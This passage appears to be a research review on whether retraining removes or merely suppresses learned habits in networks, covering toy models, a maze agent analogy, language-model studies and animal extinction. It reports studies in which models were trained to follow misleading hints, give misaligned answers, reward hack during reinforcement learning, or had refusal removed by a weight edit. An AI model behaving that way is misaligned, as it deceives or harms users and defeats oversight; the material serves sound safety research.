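Weight decay of strength *λ* takes about 1/(*ηλ*) steps to have a large effect. With *η* = 0.0001 and *λ* = 0.1, that would be 100,000 steps. When this time was shorter than the time random drift needed to erase the representations, they disappeared sooner. The behaviour changed at the same speed whatever the value of *λ*. Pulling the parameters toward the values they had before fine-tuning delayed the loss of the representations, or prevented it for the whole run when the pull was strong, but the network still stopped producing deleted rules. Changing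 the behaviour therefore required only a small change in the parameters.

The maze agents also trained with Adam, at five times the standard learning rate of the grammar experiments. If the same scaling held, random drift would act 25 times as fast per update. This estimate is rough because Luo and colleagues did not study reinforcement learning, where the updates may contain a different amount of noise. The difference in the data matters more, because it lets retraining act on the mouse's heuristic directly instead of relying on drift. A retrained mouse keeps encountering the corner without cheese, whereas the deleted grammar rules never appear in the new sequences.

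Behaviour also changed before ability in more natural text. Luo and colleagues trained a 34-million-parameter model on English and French, then continued with English alone. The model nearly stopped writing French well before 100 steps, but it began to lose its ability to tell coherent French sentences from ones with shuffled words only after about 100 steps. The results were similar with Turkish in place of French. In two larger code-writing models, they found a similar delay only in some cases.

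### Relearning the deleted rules

To test relearning, Luo and colleagues retrained copies of the grammar network, saved at different points in fine-tuning, on the full grammar. They counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45% of the network's choices at a given level; in the original grammar, the share is 50%. The control was the same kind of network starting from random parameters.

| Level in the tree | Relearning while the representations are intact | Relearning after they are lost |
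|---|---|---|
| Top | Faster than the control | Faster than the control |
| Two middle levels | Faster than the control | Slower than the control |
| Bottom | Slower than the control | Slower than the control |

At the bottom level, relearning was slow even while the representations were intact. A random network learns these rules within very few steps, whereas retraining the fine-tuned network first has to undo the suppression of them. At every level, relearning began to slow while the linear probe still scored close to 1, because further fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable.

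The faster relearning at higher levels is also hard to interpret, because the random network had to learn the parts of the grammar that the fine-tuned network never stopped using. A network trained from the start on only the remaining rules would be a better comparison. The grammar results come from a single run.

The bilingual experiment did include such a control, a model trained only on the language the researchers kept. The fine-tuned model could recover the other language immediately until its representations of that language deteriorated, after which its ability to relearn it dropped sharply.

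### When a suppressed signal can be recovered

*Hidden not Deleted* used networks small enough to trace a feature's entire path to the output. Each network compressed 16 numbers into four and then reconstructed all 16. Each number represented a feature present in about a tenth of the inputs. In the main experiments, features A and B pointed in opposite directions along the same axis in the compressed layer.

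After ordinary training, the researchers penalised the output for B. Because B still appeared in the inputs and the loss still partly rewarded reconstructing it, this was suppression by penalty, not by contradicting data. For an input in which B has size *t*, the loss on its output *y* was

$$\frac{(y-t)^2}{16} + y^2$$

which is lowest at *y* = *t*/17. A network could therefore minimise the loss by reporting B exactly as before at one seventeenth of the strength. In practice, training reduced the output almost entirely to zero.

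Whether the researchers could bring B back depended on which parameters were free to change. When they froze the layer that compresses the inputs, restoring one parameter, the bias of B's output, raised the average detection score across 100 networks from 0.505 to 0.815, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But freezing the layer guaranteed that B's signal would survive below the output's threshold. When the layer could learn as fast as the rest of the network, the same repair gave a score of 0.501. B's contribution to the compressed layer had shrunk from 0.2000 to 0.0023.

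Adding a trainable layer also made the repair much less effective, even with the first layer frozen. The repair raised the score only from 0.509 to 0.538, whereas the score before suppression was 0.787. The maze agent has many more layers, so restoring one parameter would be a poor test of whether its corner heuristic had survived retraining.

Another attempted repair produced a false recovery. Taking the absolute value of the suppressed signal made B's output larger, but that output responded more to A than to B, and the detection score fell to 0.159, far below chance. An experiment that reactivates a mouse's corner heuristic would need a similar check, including tests in mazes where the original mouse would not have gone to the corner.

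B's contribution shrank even without the penalty. To find the cause, the researchers took 30 networks that already suppressed B, unfroze the compressed layer and continued training in three ways.

| Further training | Size of B's contribution | Linear probe for B | Flexible probe for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 |
| Other 15 outputs, B present in inputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 |
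| Other 15 outputs, B absent from inputs | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 |
| B's output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 |

Training the other outputs almost eliminated B's contribution, even though the loss no longer included B's output. B still appeared in the inputs and disturbed the reconstruction of the other features, so training shrank its contribution. When B was absent from the inputs, its contribution stayed exactly the same. Under simplifying assumptions, the paper proves that the disturbance changes the loss on the other outputs to

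$$L(v) = L(0) + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,v^{\mathsf T} H v$$

Here *v* is B's contribution to the compressed layer, *σ*² is the variance of B, *n* is the number of outputs in the loss, and *H* measures how strongly those outputs respond to changes in the layer. Training shrinks only the parts of *v* that affect the other outputs.

None of these networks used weight decay, so interference can also remove a push that the network has cancelled or gated. A leftover corner signal could shrink because it interferes with other computations in the same layers. However, the proof assumes that the leftover signal is independent of the information those computations require. A mouse may use the corner's position to find its way, and training might then preserve the signal.

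Removal was also incomplete. After the networks were trained on the other outputs, a flexible probe built from decision trees still detected B with a score of 0.718. Adding a small amount of noise to the compressed layer lowered that score to 0.506, so the remaining trace of B was faint.

### Forgetting that reverses itself

Old knowledge can disappear from a network's behaviour and then return without any further training on it. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a transformer facts about invented people, such as their home towns. They split the possible answers into two halves, one for people in group A and the other for people in group B. They then trained the network only on new people whose answers came from group B's half. These new facts didn't mention the people in group A or contradict anything about them.

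Recall of group A's facts collapsed before the network had learned the new ones. It then partly recovered, although group A never reappeared in training, and later declined slowly. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of the old facts only declined slowly.

To explain the collapse, Palit and colleagues built a simplified model with two layers. Because sentences about different people have the same form, the network represents them partly in the same way, so a correction for one fact affects the others. If *α* measures how much the representations have in common, the activations $h_a$ for an old fact change at a rate of about

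$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} = -\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average error signal from the new facts. All the old facts therefore move together in a direction that favours the new answers, while the differences between them remain almost intact. In the terms used for the mouse, a general push toward the new answers outweighs the old facts.

The recovery depends on normalisation, which rescales the activations to a fixed overall size. When the common shift is large, normalisation shrinks the differences between facts. At first this helps with the new facts, because the network's individual guesses about them are wrong. Once the network has learned the right answers, the shift interferes with them, and training reverses the shift. In the simplified model, removing normalisation made the collapse permanent.

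Interventions on trained networks support this explanation. In the transformer, the researchers subtracted the average change in the scores across group A's facts, which eliminated the collapse and left only the slow decline. They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, on new facts and removed the largest direction of change from the update to each weight matrix. This restored most of the lost facts, whereas removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

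OLMo recovered its old facts by itself when the new ones were about invented people with random answers, but not when they were about real products, whose type hinted at the manufacturer. The researchers think the common shift continued to help with these products, so training never removed it.

Retraining a mouse could also produce a common shift, such as a general change in how strongly it favours going up. The corner heuristic might then seem gone while its underlying computation remained. The heuristic would be less likely to return during training than the facts about group A, because going to the corner would now reduce the mouse's reward. One could test for this with Palit and colleagues' edit, by removing the largest direction of change from the retrained mouse's weights and seeing whether it heads for the corner again. Removing a random direction of the same size would show whether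 any effect was specific to the largest one.

### A penalised feature rebuilt elsewhere

A network can also rebuild a feature after researchers block its original representation. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, studied this with Waterbirds, a set of composite images in which land birds usually appear over land and water birds over water. In their version, the background matched the type of bird in all 2,066 training images, so a classifier could get every one right by looking only at the background.

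To discourage the classifier from relying on the background, the researchers showed DINOv2, a pretrained vision model, 64 birds on both backgrounds. They used the average difference between the activations for the two backgrounds as a direction representing the background. During training, they penalised the classifier for letting that direction influence its answer. This differs from decorrelating training because no training label contradicted the background.

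When the researchers kept penalising the original direction, the model began to represent the background along a different one, so they recalculated the direction during training. Doing this every 50 steps kept up with the change and raised accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from about 85% to 95%. Ordinary training gave 51.6%.

A small linear model shows how the rebuilding starts. An encoder turns the input into activations, a fixed operation *P* removes the direction that originally carried the unwanted feature, and an output layer with weights *w* reads what is left. If $W_u$ stands for the encoder's weights on the unwanted feature $x_u$, then during training

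$$\frac{dW_u}{dt} = -\,(Pw)\;\mathbb{E}[\delta\,x_u]$$

where *δ* is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. The old representation lies along the removed direction, where *P* blocks all gradients, so it stays frozen. A new one grows along *Pw*, a direction that the output layer already reads. It starts to grow at once, because the right-hand side doesn't depend on how much of the new representation exists.

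The average $\mathbb{E}[\delta\,x_u]$ determines whether this applies to decorrelating training. With squared loss, just after an exact removal, it equals minus the weight that the best linear predictor would give the unwanted feature. In Waterbirds that weight can be large because the background predicts the answer. If retraining makes the corner completely uninformative, the corner's weight is zero and the model predicts no rebuilding. If the corner still indicates the correct turn 98% of the time, as in the earlier example of partial decorrelation, there is still an incentive to rebuild. The calculation covers supervised learning, but the same incentive exists for an agent whose reward still favours the corner.

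Repeated removal can leave a feature in a form that simple probes miss. In a slightly larger synthetic network, Fel and colleagues recalculated the removed direction at different intervals. When removals were 20 or more steps apart, a linear probe could read the rebuilt feature well. When they were 10 or fewer steps apart, the linear probe found almost nothing, but a small neural-network probe predicted the feature almost perfectly. Just after another removal, the synthetic network's accuracy was 0.80. The maximum for a network that did not use the feature was 0.652, so the synthetic network was still using it. These results come from a single run.

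Something similar happened in the vision model when the researchers repeatedly erased the background information that a linear probe could use at an intermediate layer. A new linear probe at that layer scored 0.59, close to chance, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98, and linear probes could read the background again two layers later. If a linear probe failed to find the corner signal at one layer of a retrained mouse, that would therefore be weak evidence that the signal had gone.

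Some penalties appeared to remove information about the background from the layer they targeted. One penalty measured the background's influence by multiplying the output's sensitivity to the background direction by the strength of the activations along that direction. The model could satisfy this penalty by no longer representing the background, and its activations for the two backgrounds merged. Even a newly trained nonlinear probe then failed to identify the background at the final layer. A penalty on sensitivity alone changed how the output used the background but left the information readable. Whether training removes the information therefore depends on the objective, even when both objectives improve behaviour.

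### When the new data contradict the old behaviour

Fine-tuning can leave a network's habits almost unchanged when the training data doesn't contradict them. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined the attention heads of a vision transformer pretrained on ordinary photographs. These heads control which parts of an image contribute to later computations. One of the 144 heads focused on the top-left corner in 123 of 200 chest X-rays, mostly when that corner contained text such as a hospital label. After the researchers fine-tuned all the layers on X-rays, it still focused there in 121 of those 123 images. They argue that the labels were correlated with how common disease was at each hospital, so relying on them never caused errors in training.

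That is useful as a contrast with decorrelating training but poor evidence of a retained heuristic. The head already had this tendency before the model trained on X-rays, and it may not have influenced the diagnosis. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi disabled the same head in a separately trained X-ray classifier, predictions changed for 4.9% of the images where the head focused on the corner and 5.2% of the others. They suggest that other heads carried the same information, but the result also fits the simpler explanation that the classifier made little use of the text. They also fine-tuned on only 200 images.

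Earlier experiments had already found that networks kept old abilities after fine-tuning changed their behaviour, mostly in cases where those abilities were still useful. Jain and colleagues trained transformers to count letters in a string, almost always *a*, and then fine-tuned them to count *b*. In one version, every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the networks could count *a* as before and add one. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the old answers and made the new ones worse. The researchers call such a small addition to an old ability a wrapper. Because counting *a* was still useful in this version, the closest maze equivalent would be further training with the cheese near the corner.

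They also built transformers directly from a program for counting *a*, so they knew exactly what the networks computed before fine-tuning. Training these networks to count *b* changed the original attention pattern only when the number of *a*'s no longer predicted the number of *b*'s and the learning rate was large enough. Removing this correlation is similar to decorrelating training, since the old count now gives wrong answers. With a small learning rate, however, the network continued to attend to *a* even though this no longer helped.

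In a third experiment, Jain and colleagues fine-tuned small story-writing models to stop including plot twists. One method reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as in a control model that had never trained on twists. After 30 steps of retraining on twists, the share was 44% or 56%, depending on the learning rate, compared with 31% for the control. The ability had partly survived, but the researchers had again tried to remove it mainly by leaving stories with twists out of the data.

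Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, approached the same problem by comparing the parameters of different networks. They showed that two networks rely on different mechanisms if the loss rises along the straight path between their parameters. They also found that ordinary fine-tuning can fail to end a network's reliance on a misleading cue, and they developed a method that uses these paths to change the mechanism deliberately. But ordinary fine-tuning data may not contradict the cue, so the fine-tuning result alone doesn't show that decorrelating training fails.

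*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) retrains only a classifier's last layer, using a small set of examples with equal numbers from each combination of class and misleading cue. The cue doesn't predict the class in these examples, but the earlier layers cannot change, so anything in them that detects the cue remains. At best, the last layer stops using it. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on data that included medical images and found that it can improve accuracy for the group with the worst results but remains susceptible to misleading cues. Decorrelating training can thus leave some of a cue's influence in place, at least when it can change only one layer.

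These classifiers receive the correct answer for every counterexample, whereas the mouse learns only from its rewards. For the reasons given earlier, this difference could make contradicting data slower to remove a heuristic in the mouse, even if both networks could change at every layer.

Luo and colleagues also let the whole network change while training it on data that contradicted what it had learned. They replaced all the rules at one level of the grammar with newly drawn ones, so a familiar pair of symbols could have a different meaning. The network's predictions soon became about as good as those of a network that ignored the redrawn level and everything above it. It then relearned those levels one after another, which took much longer. After the earlier deletions, by contrast, the network had kept using its old interpretation for a long time.

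The network had therefore stopped relying on the old meanings, but the experiment doesn't show whether it had lost them, because the probes measured only how well it represented the new grammar. Luo and colleagues could repeat the experiment with a probe for the old meanings and, as a control, a network trained only on the new rules. If the retrained network represented the old meanings no better than the control did, and relearned them no faster than the control learned them, that would be good evidence that training on contradicting data had removed them.

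## Language models whose unwanted habits were trained away

Researchers have also tested whether retraining removes habits from much larger networks. They give a language model an unwanted habit, train the habit away, and then check whether more training or a different context brings it back.

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of correcting such habits and measures how long each correction lasts. The researchers built two kinds of test model.

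The first habit has a narrow trigger. Some multiple-choice questions come with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor favours it, and the model tends to pick that option. He and colleagues fine-tuned two models on answers that followed these hints. They then took the questions each model got right without a hint and counted how often adding one switched its answer to the hinted option. Fine-tuning raised this rate from 26.1% to 70.3% in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and from 19.8% to 71.9% in Qwen3-4B, a smaller model.

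The second habit has no specific trigger. Betley et al. had found in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gives harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. He et al. reproduced it in GPT-OSS-20B. Another language model judged 29.5% of the fine-tuned model's answers to open-ended questions to be misaligned.

The model with the narrow trigger is the better comparison for the maze. To correct it, the researchers used 1,000 new questions, each with a misleading hint and the right answer. These are disagreement episodes, since following the hint and answering correctly require different choices. For the other model, they had no trigger to target, so they mainly used 500 general examples of safe behaviour.

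### Bringing the habit back

The simplest correction was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. Another was GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. He and colleagues also developed PEARL, a variant of GRPO that begins some answers with text from the misbehaving model and rewards the corrected model for recovering from there. The maze equivalent would be to start some episodes with the mouse already partway to the corner.

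The researchers then tried to bring the habit back by training the corrected models either on more examples of the old habit or on 6,000 harmless reasoning examples unrelated to it. The table shows how often GPT-OSS-20B followed misleading hints.

| Correction | Right after correction | After 500 examples of the habit | After 2,000 examples of the habit | After harmless reasoning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
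| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

Gradient ascent, which directly lowered the probability of the old answers, did much worse. It left the rate at 44.7% and damaged the model's general coherence.

PEARL held up best here, but all three models followed hints again after enough examples. That alone doesn't show that the habit survived, because He and colleagues report no control model that learned the habit for the first time.

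The harmless data are more informative, since they gave the models no reason to follow hints. The rate of following hints still roughly doubled, so some tendency to follow them had probably survived the correction, though it may not have been the planted habit. The original model already followed 26.1% of misleading hints, and none of the corrected models came close to that rate after training on the reasoning data. The extra training may have brought back some of this older tendency.

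In the two-weight model, training only on disagreement episodes eventually makes the agent avoid the misleading cue. The language models showed no sign of this. A model that had learned to rule out the hinted option should do better with a misleading hint than without one, but after supervised fine-tuning, GPT-OSS-20B answered 51.1% of questions correctly with a misleading hint and 57.2% without.

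The ranking changed on Qwen3-4B. After training on 500 examples of the old habit, the models corrected with PEARL and with supervised fine-tuning both followed about 7.5% of hints, but after 2,000 examples the supervised model followed fewer. He and colleagues attribute this to corrective examples that targeted the trigger directly. Training on the harmless data had little effect on these two models, which then followed 4.0% and 4.5% of hints.

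### A control for emergent misalignment

For the habit without a specific trigger, He and colleagues did run the control that a relearning test needs. They also trained the original GPT-OSS-20B, which had never been misaligned, on the insecure code. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Model | Before this training | After 2,000 insecure-code examples | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
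| Original model, never misaligned | 1.45% | 13.31% | 26.52% |
| Corrected by supervised fine-tuning on safe answers | 3.83% | 7.21% | 14.82% |
| Corrected by supervised fine-tuning on secure code | 4.58% | 11.29% | 16.84% |
| Corrected by GRPO | 3.15% | 4.30% | 6.28% |
| Corrected by PEARL | 1.02% | 1.15% | 1.67% |

He et al. call the supervised correction fragile because misalignment came back. But the corrected model became misaligned again more slowly than the original model first did, whereas a retained habit should have made it faster.

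As in the grammar experiments, though, slow relearning could mean either that the correction removed the habit and made the model harder to corrupt, or that it only suppressed the habit strongly. A model given the same safety training without ever being trained on insecure code would help to tell these apart, but the study has no such control.

Harmless reasoning data did not revive this habit. After supervised correction, the misalignment rate even fell, from 3.62% to 0.88%.

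PEARL's advantage comes largely from practising recovery from partial answers. When He and colleagues gave ordinary GRPO as many sampled answers per question as PEARL, misalignment reached 1.50% after training on 18,000 insecure-code examples, compared with 0.12% for PEARL. Training the model to imitate written recoveries from the same partial answers was much less durable, and misalignment ended at 12.54%. The effects of decorrelating training on the mouse might therefore last longer if some episodes started far along the routes that the corner heuristic favours. PEARL's effects may last because it removes the habit or because it suppresses the habit in more situations. The researchers did not look inside the networks to determine which.

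### Models that look corrected until the context changes

A habit can also return without further training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. When the researchers asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, which resembled the original training, the rate of misaligned answers was about ten times higher.

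The rate of misaligned answers was still only 0.41%, or about ten in 2,400 (800 answers from each of three training runs). GPT-4o without any fine-tuning gave none, so some of the habit had probably survived, but the later training had suppressed it in the coding context too. By comparison, models trained on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% conversation gave misaligned answers 25.0% of the time with the same instruction.

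Mixing the two kinds of data from the start hid the habit more than it weakened it. On the usual questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in every mixture with up to 90% insecure code. With the coding instruction, a mixture with only 20% insecure code produced misaligned answers 22.3% of the time in GPT-4o and 31.2% in the newer GPT-4.1.

Unlike mixed training in the maze, these mixtures contained no disagreement episodes. Every coding request received insecure code, and the harmless examples were conversations. Training therefore reinforced the habit on coding requests and good behaviour in conversations, and the models learned both.

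In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues made the condition explicit. They trained GPT-4o on recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient whenever the dish included fish or seafood, and were safe otherwise. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. The misaligned answers had spread beyond recipes but still depended on a sea-related cue, much as the mouse's gated push depended on the colour of the walls.

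The third intervention, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look requested, so that the model is less likely to adopt it generally. In one test, fine-tuning made GPT-4.1 identify itself as Hitler 31% of the time in response to a particular format. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated this in most runs, as long as the instruction was absent afterwards. Restoring the instruction raised the rate to close to 100%. Even telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the persona back.

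Inoculation worked better when the training examples were close to what the model would have written. After training on deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the original instruction 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the effect in another model.

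Dubiński and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on bad data creates both a general tendency and one tied to context, and that the usual remedies mostly affect the general one. This matches the definition of a gated heuristic. However, their evidence is behavioural, and a push toward bad behaviour that the network computes only in coding contexts would produce the same behaviour as one it always computes but usually blocks.

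### Reward hacking in production training

Researchers trained all of these habits into the models with examples they chose. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, studied a habit that developed through reinforcement learning, as the mouse's did. Their models learned reward hacking, exploiting flaws in how a task is graded instead of doing the task, and became misaligned more broadly.

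According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid's team then applied safety training based on human feedback, using prompts that resembled ordinary chats. Misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained in agentic tests, where the model carries out a task instead of answering a question.

The misalignment persisted in situations that the safety training did not cover, so its persistence is weak evidence about a habit that training contradicts in every situation. The maze experiments with cheese in a small region near the corner had the same limitation.

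MacDiarmid and colleagues had more success using inoculation prompting during reinforcement learning, where it reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%. When they instead added the inoculation prompt to finished episodes and fine-tuned on those, misalignment still appeared, especially in agentic tests.

### When the internal feature falls too

The strongest evidence for a more thorough correction comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for changes inside GPT-4o after it was trained on insecure code or bad advice. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

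One feature, called the toxic persona, normally responds to text such as quotes from morally dubious characters. It became more active in all the misaligned models examined. Adding it to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed such answers.

The researchers then took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on good examples. About 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The toxic persona feature became less active in both cases, so the correction affected the model's internal activity as well as its output.

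In the model corrected with health advice, however, the feature stayed above its original level, and that model was more likely to write insecure code than the one corrected with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training in the original domain may reverse the earlier fine-tuning more effectively, while training in another domain mainly stops its effects from spreading. This supports the idea that corrective data work best when they contradict a habit in the context where the model learned it.

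When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was already clearly more active, although the model's answers still scored zero for misalignment. A return to the feature's original level is therefore better evidence of correction than good answers alone. But Wang and colleagues' standard procedure averages the feature's activity over 44 general questions, none about code. This average could miss a persona that had become active only in coding contexts, which Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest is possible.

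The feature also existed before the bad training, so correcting the model can't mean deleting it. GPT-4o acquired it from ordinary text, presumably because it helps to predict what unpleasant characters will say. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering previously aligned models by adding a single one of these features raised misalignment to as much as 62%. If steering brought back a corrected model's bad behaviour, that would not be evidence that the model had kept the habit, because the same steering works on models that never had it.

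One feature may not be the whole mechanism, so checking it alone could miss a habit that depends on something else. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing a persona direction throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, while removing a random direction reduced it only to 4.4%. That experiment used low-rank fine-tuning, which restricts how the weights can change. The paper also describes earlier work in which low-rank fine-tuning used the persona but full fine-tuning on the same data did not.

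### Did the quick correction last?

He and colleagues tested the secure-code remedy on GPT-OSS-20B, using 6,000 examples. When they trained the corrected model on insecure code again, misalignment returned, but no faster than it had appeared in the original model (see the second table). The judge's average alignment score, on a scale from 0 to 100, supports the same conclusion. After 2,000 insecure-code examples it was 68 for the corrected model and 64 for the original, and after 18,000 it was 52 and 49.

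By this measure, the corrected model was almost as easy to misalign as one that had never been misaligned, with no sign that its earlier misalignment made it easier to misalign again. Of the language model results here, this comes closest to showing that training removed a habit. The corrective data also came from the same domain as the habit.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found the opposite. They trained models on misaligned answers, then on harmless ones, then on misaligned answers again. For the last stage, they chose copies whose misalignment had fallen back to about its original level. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster misalignment came back.

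They explain this with a formula for how fine-tuning changes the probability *S* of a good answer. In the simplest case, where each answer is a single token and all answers are equally easy to adjust, it is

$$\Delta S = \eta\,S(1-S)\Big[(\pi^+-\pi^-)\cdot p \;-\; S\sum_i(\pi^+_i)^2 \;+\; (1-S)\sum_j(\pi^-_j)^2\Big]$$

Here *η* is the learning rate and *p* is the distribution of answers in the training data. The model's good answers have the distribution $\pi^+$ and its bad ones $\pi^-$. The first term in the brackets is the pull of the new data. The other two terms depend only on the model's current answers and tend to reverse the model's current state, especially if its answers in that state are all alike.

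Two models with the same *S* can respond very differently to the same data. Suppose both give a bad answer 1% of the time and the new data contain only one particular bad answer. That answer might make up 1% of the bad answers from a model that never had the habit, but still make up half of those from a retrained model. If the good answers are varied enough that their term can be ignored, the retrained model initially moves toward bad behaviour about 50 times as fast.

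Fast relearning can thus result from what a model does on the rare occasions when it misbehaves, even if it is no more likely to misbehave overall. Huang and colleagues did not measure these distributions in their language models, so their experiments support the formula only indirectly. The explanation also applies less well to a mouse at a fork, because the mouse has only one possible wrong turn.

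The two studies may disagree because they corrected their models for different lengths of time. Huang and colleagues picked copies whose behaviour had only just returned to normal, whereas He and colleagues trained on a fixed set of 6,000 examples. Luo and colleagues found that behaviour changes long before representations do, which would imply a head start for Huang's models and a smaller one for He's. The models and corrective data also differed, so this is only a possible explanation.

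*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) questions how quick the correction is. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to correct the model, and it resisted another round of training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid correction largely disappeared and they could misalign the corrected model again. The model may originally have learned something about length as well as about good advice. Matching lengths would also be a useful check on other claims of quick correction, including those of Wang and colleagues.

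### Behaviour that returned while the edit stayed

The studies so far used training both to create a habit and to correct it. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) began by editing the weights directly, so they could measure exactly how much of the edit later training reversed.

Language models usually refuse harmful requests, and earlier work had linked this to a direction in their activations. Glass and colleagues weakened or removed that direction in five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. If *d* is the direction and *W* a set of weights that writes into the model's main stream of activations, the edit is

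$$W_{\text{edited}} = W - a\,d\,d^{\mathsf T}W$$

where *a* = 1 removes the direction completely. On average, the share of harmful requests that the models refused fell from 90% to 6%.

The researchers then fine-tuned the edited models on a general dataset in which only about 0.1% of examples were refusals. The average refusal rate rose to 61%, and one model, SOLAR-10.7B, refused as often as before the edit. Unedited models changed little under the same training.

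To see whether training had reversed the edit, they calculated

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert d^{\mathsf T}W_{\text{tuned}}\rVert-\lVert d^{\mathsf T}W_{\text{edited}}\rVert}{\lVert d^{\mathsf T}W\rVert-\lVert d^{\mathsf T}W_{\text{edited}}\rVert}$$

which is 0 if the direction is still as weak as after the edit and 1 if it has regained its original strength. Across all 20 runs, including others that shortened the models' answers or used reinforcement learning, the mean was 0.004. In the runs where refusal returned, it was 0.010. Training did change the weights along *d* more than along random directions, but almost none of that change restored the original pattern.

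Refusal must therefore have returned through some other mechanism. Glass and colleagues did not identify it, and they don't know whether training created it or strengthened circuits the models already had. They also did not test whether repeating the edit would suppress refusal again.

The result makes removal harder to prove by examining one component. Researchers might find that retraining had made the channels that push a mouse toward the corner inactive. If the cheese were later moved back to the corner, the habit could return through other channels while the original ones stayed inactive.

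The amount of opposing training also mattered. Reinforcement learning on a different dataset, which contained harmful requests, left the refusal rate at 7%. The models saw no written refusals and could learn only from the scores of their own answers. As with the mouse, such training is slow if the model rarely tries the better action. But Glass and colleagues warn against comparing the two methods directly, because both the data and the settings differed.

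### How a planted habit differs from the mouse's

Most of these habits came from a short round of fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, whereas the mouse developed its corner heuristic while learning to navigate over 200 million steps. A planted habit may involve a small change to a finished network, which later training can easily reverse. The corner heuristic could be more closely tied to skills the mouse still needs, so removing it may be harder than the results from planted habits suggest.

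Language models also have tendencies from pretraining, such as following hints and imitating characters, so a habit in them counts as removed once it returns to the original model's level, which may be well above zero. The original model can therefore serve as the control, whereas the mouse needs a separately trained control.

The most important difference is in the corrective data. Harmless conversation doesn't cover requests for code, and safety training on chats doesn't cover agentic tasks. A mouse in decorrelating training, by contrast, regularly finds the corner empty. The misleading hints and the secure code are the closest matches to the mouse's training, but their results differ. Some hint-following returned after unrelated training, whereas the model corrected with secure code showed no head start in relearning.

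The secure-code result would be more convincing if the correction also held in the context that exposed the habit in Dubiński and colleagues' models. Researchers could train a misaligned model on secure code until it behaved normally, then repeat the test questions with the coding instruction while measuring the toxic persona feature. If neither the misaligned answers nor the feature rose above the original model's level, it would be much less likely that the habit had survived and was only suppressed outside coding contexts.

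## What extinction in animals shows

Psychologists have long asked the same question about animals. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food gradually stops pressing when the lever no longer delivers food, a decline called extinction. The rat may have lost what it learned, or it may have learned something new that holds the old response back. In *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (2002), Bouton reviewed the evidence and concluded that extinction does not destroy the original learning.

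The case that extinction leaves the original learning in place rests on four ways an extinguished response can return: in changed surroundings (renewal), after a delay (spontaneous recovery), after a reward given regardless of the response (reinstatement), and unusually quickly when the response is rewarded again (rapid reacquisition). Much of this research is about fear of a signal that used to precede a shock, but experiments on rewarded actions are closer to the mouse's corner habit.

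### Renewal

In *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*, Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011) trained 32 rats to press a lever for food in one of two chambers, which differed in smell, floor and wall pattern. After five sessions, half the rats had four sessions without food in the same chamber, and the other half had four without food in the other chamber. Every rat then spent ten minutes in each chamber, still without food.

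All 32 rats pressed more outside the chamber where extinction had taken place. Rats that had stopped pressing in the second chamber pressed more than ten times as much when they returned to the first. Rats that had stopped in the first chamber pressed 67.2% more in the second, where pressing had never earned them anything.

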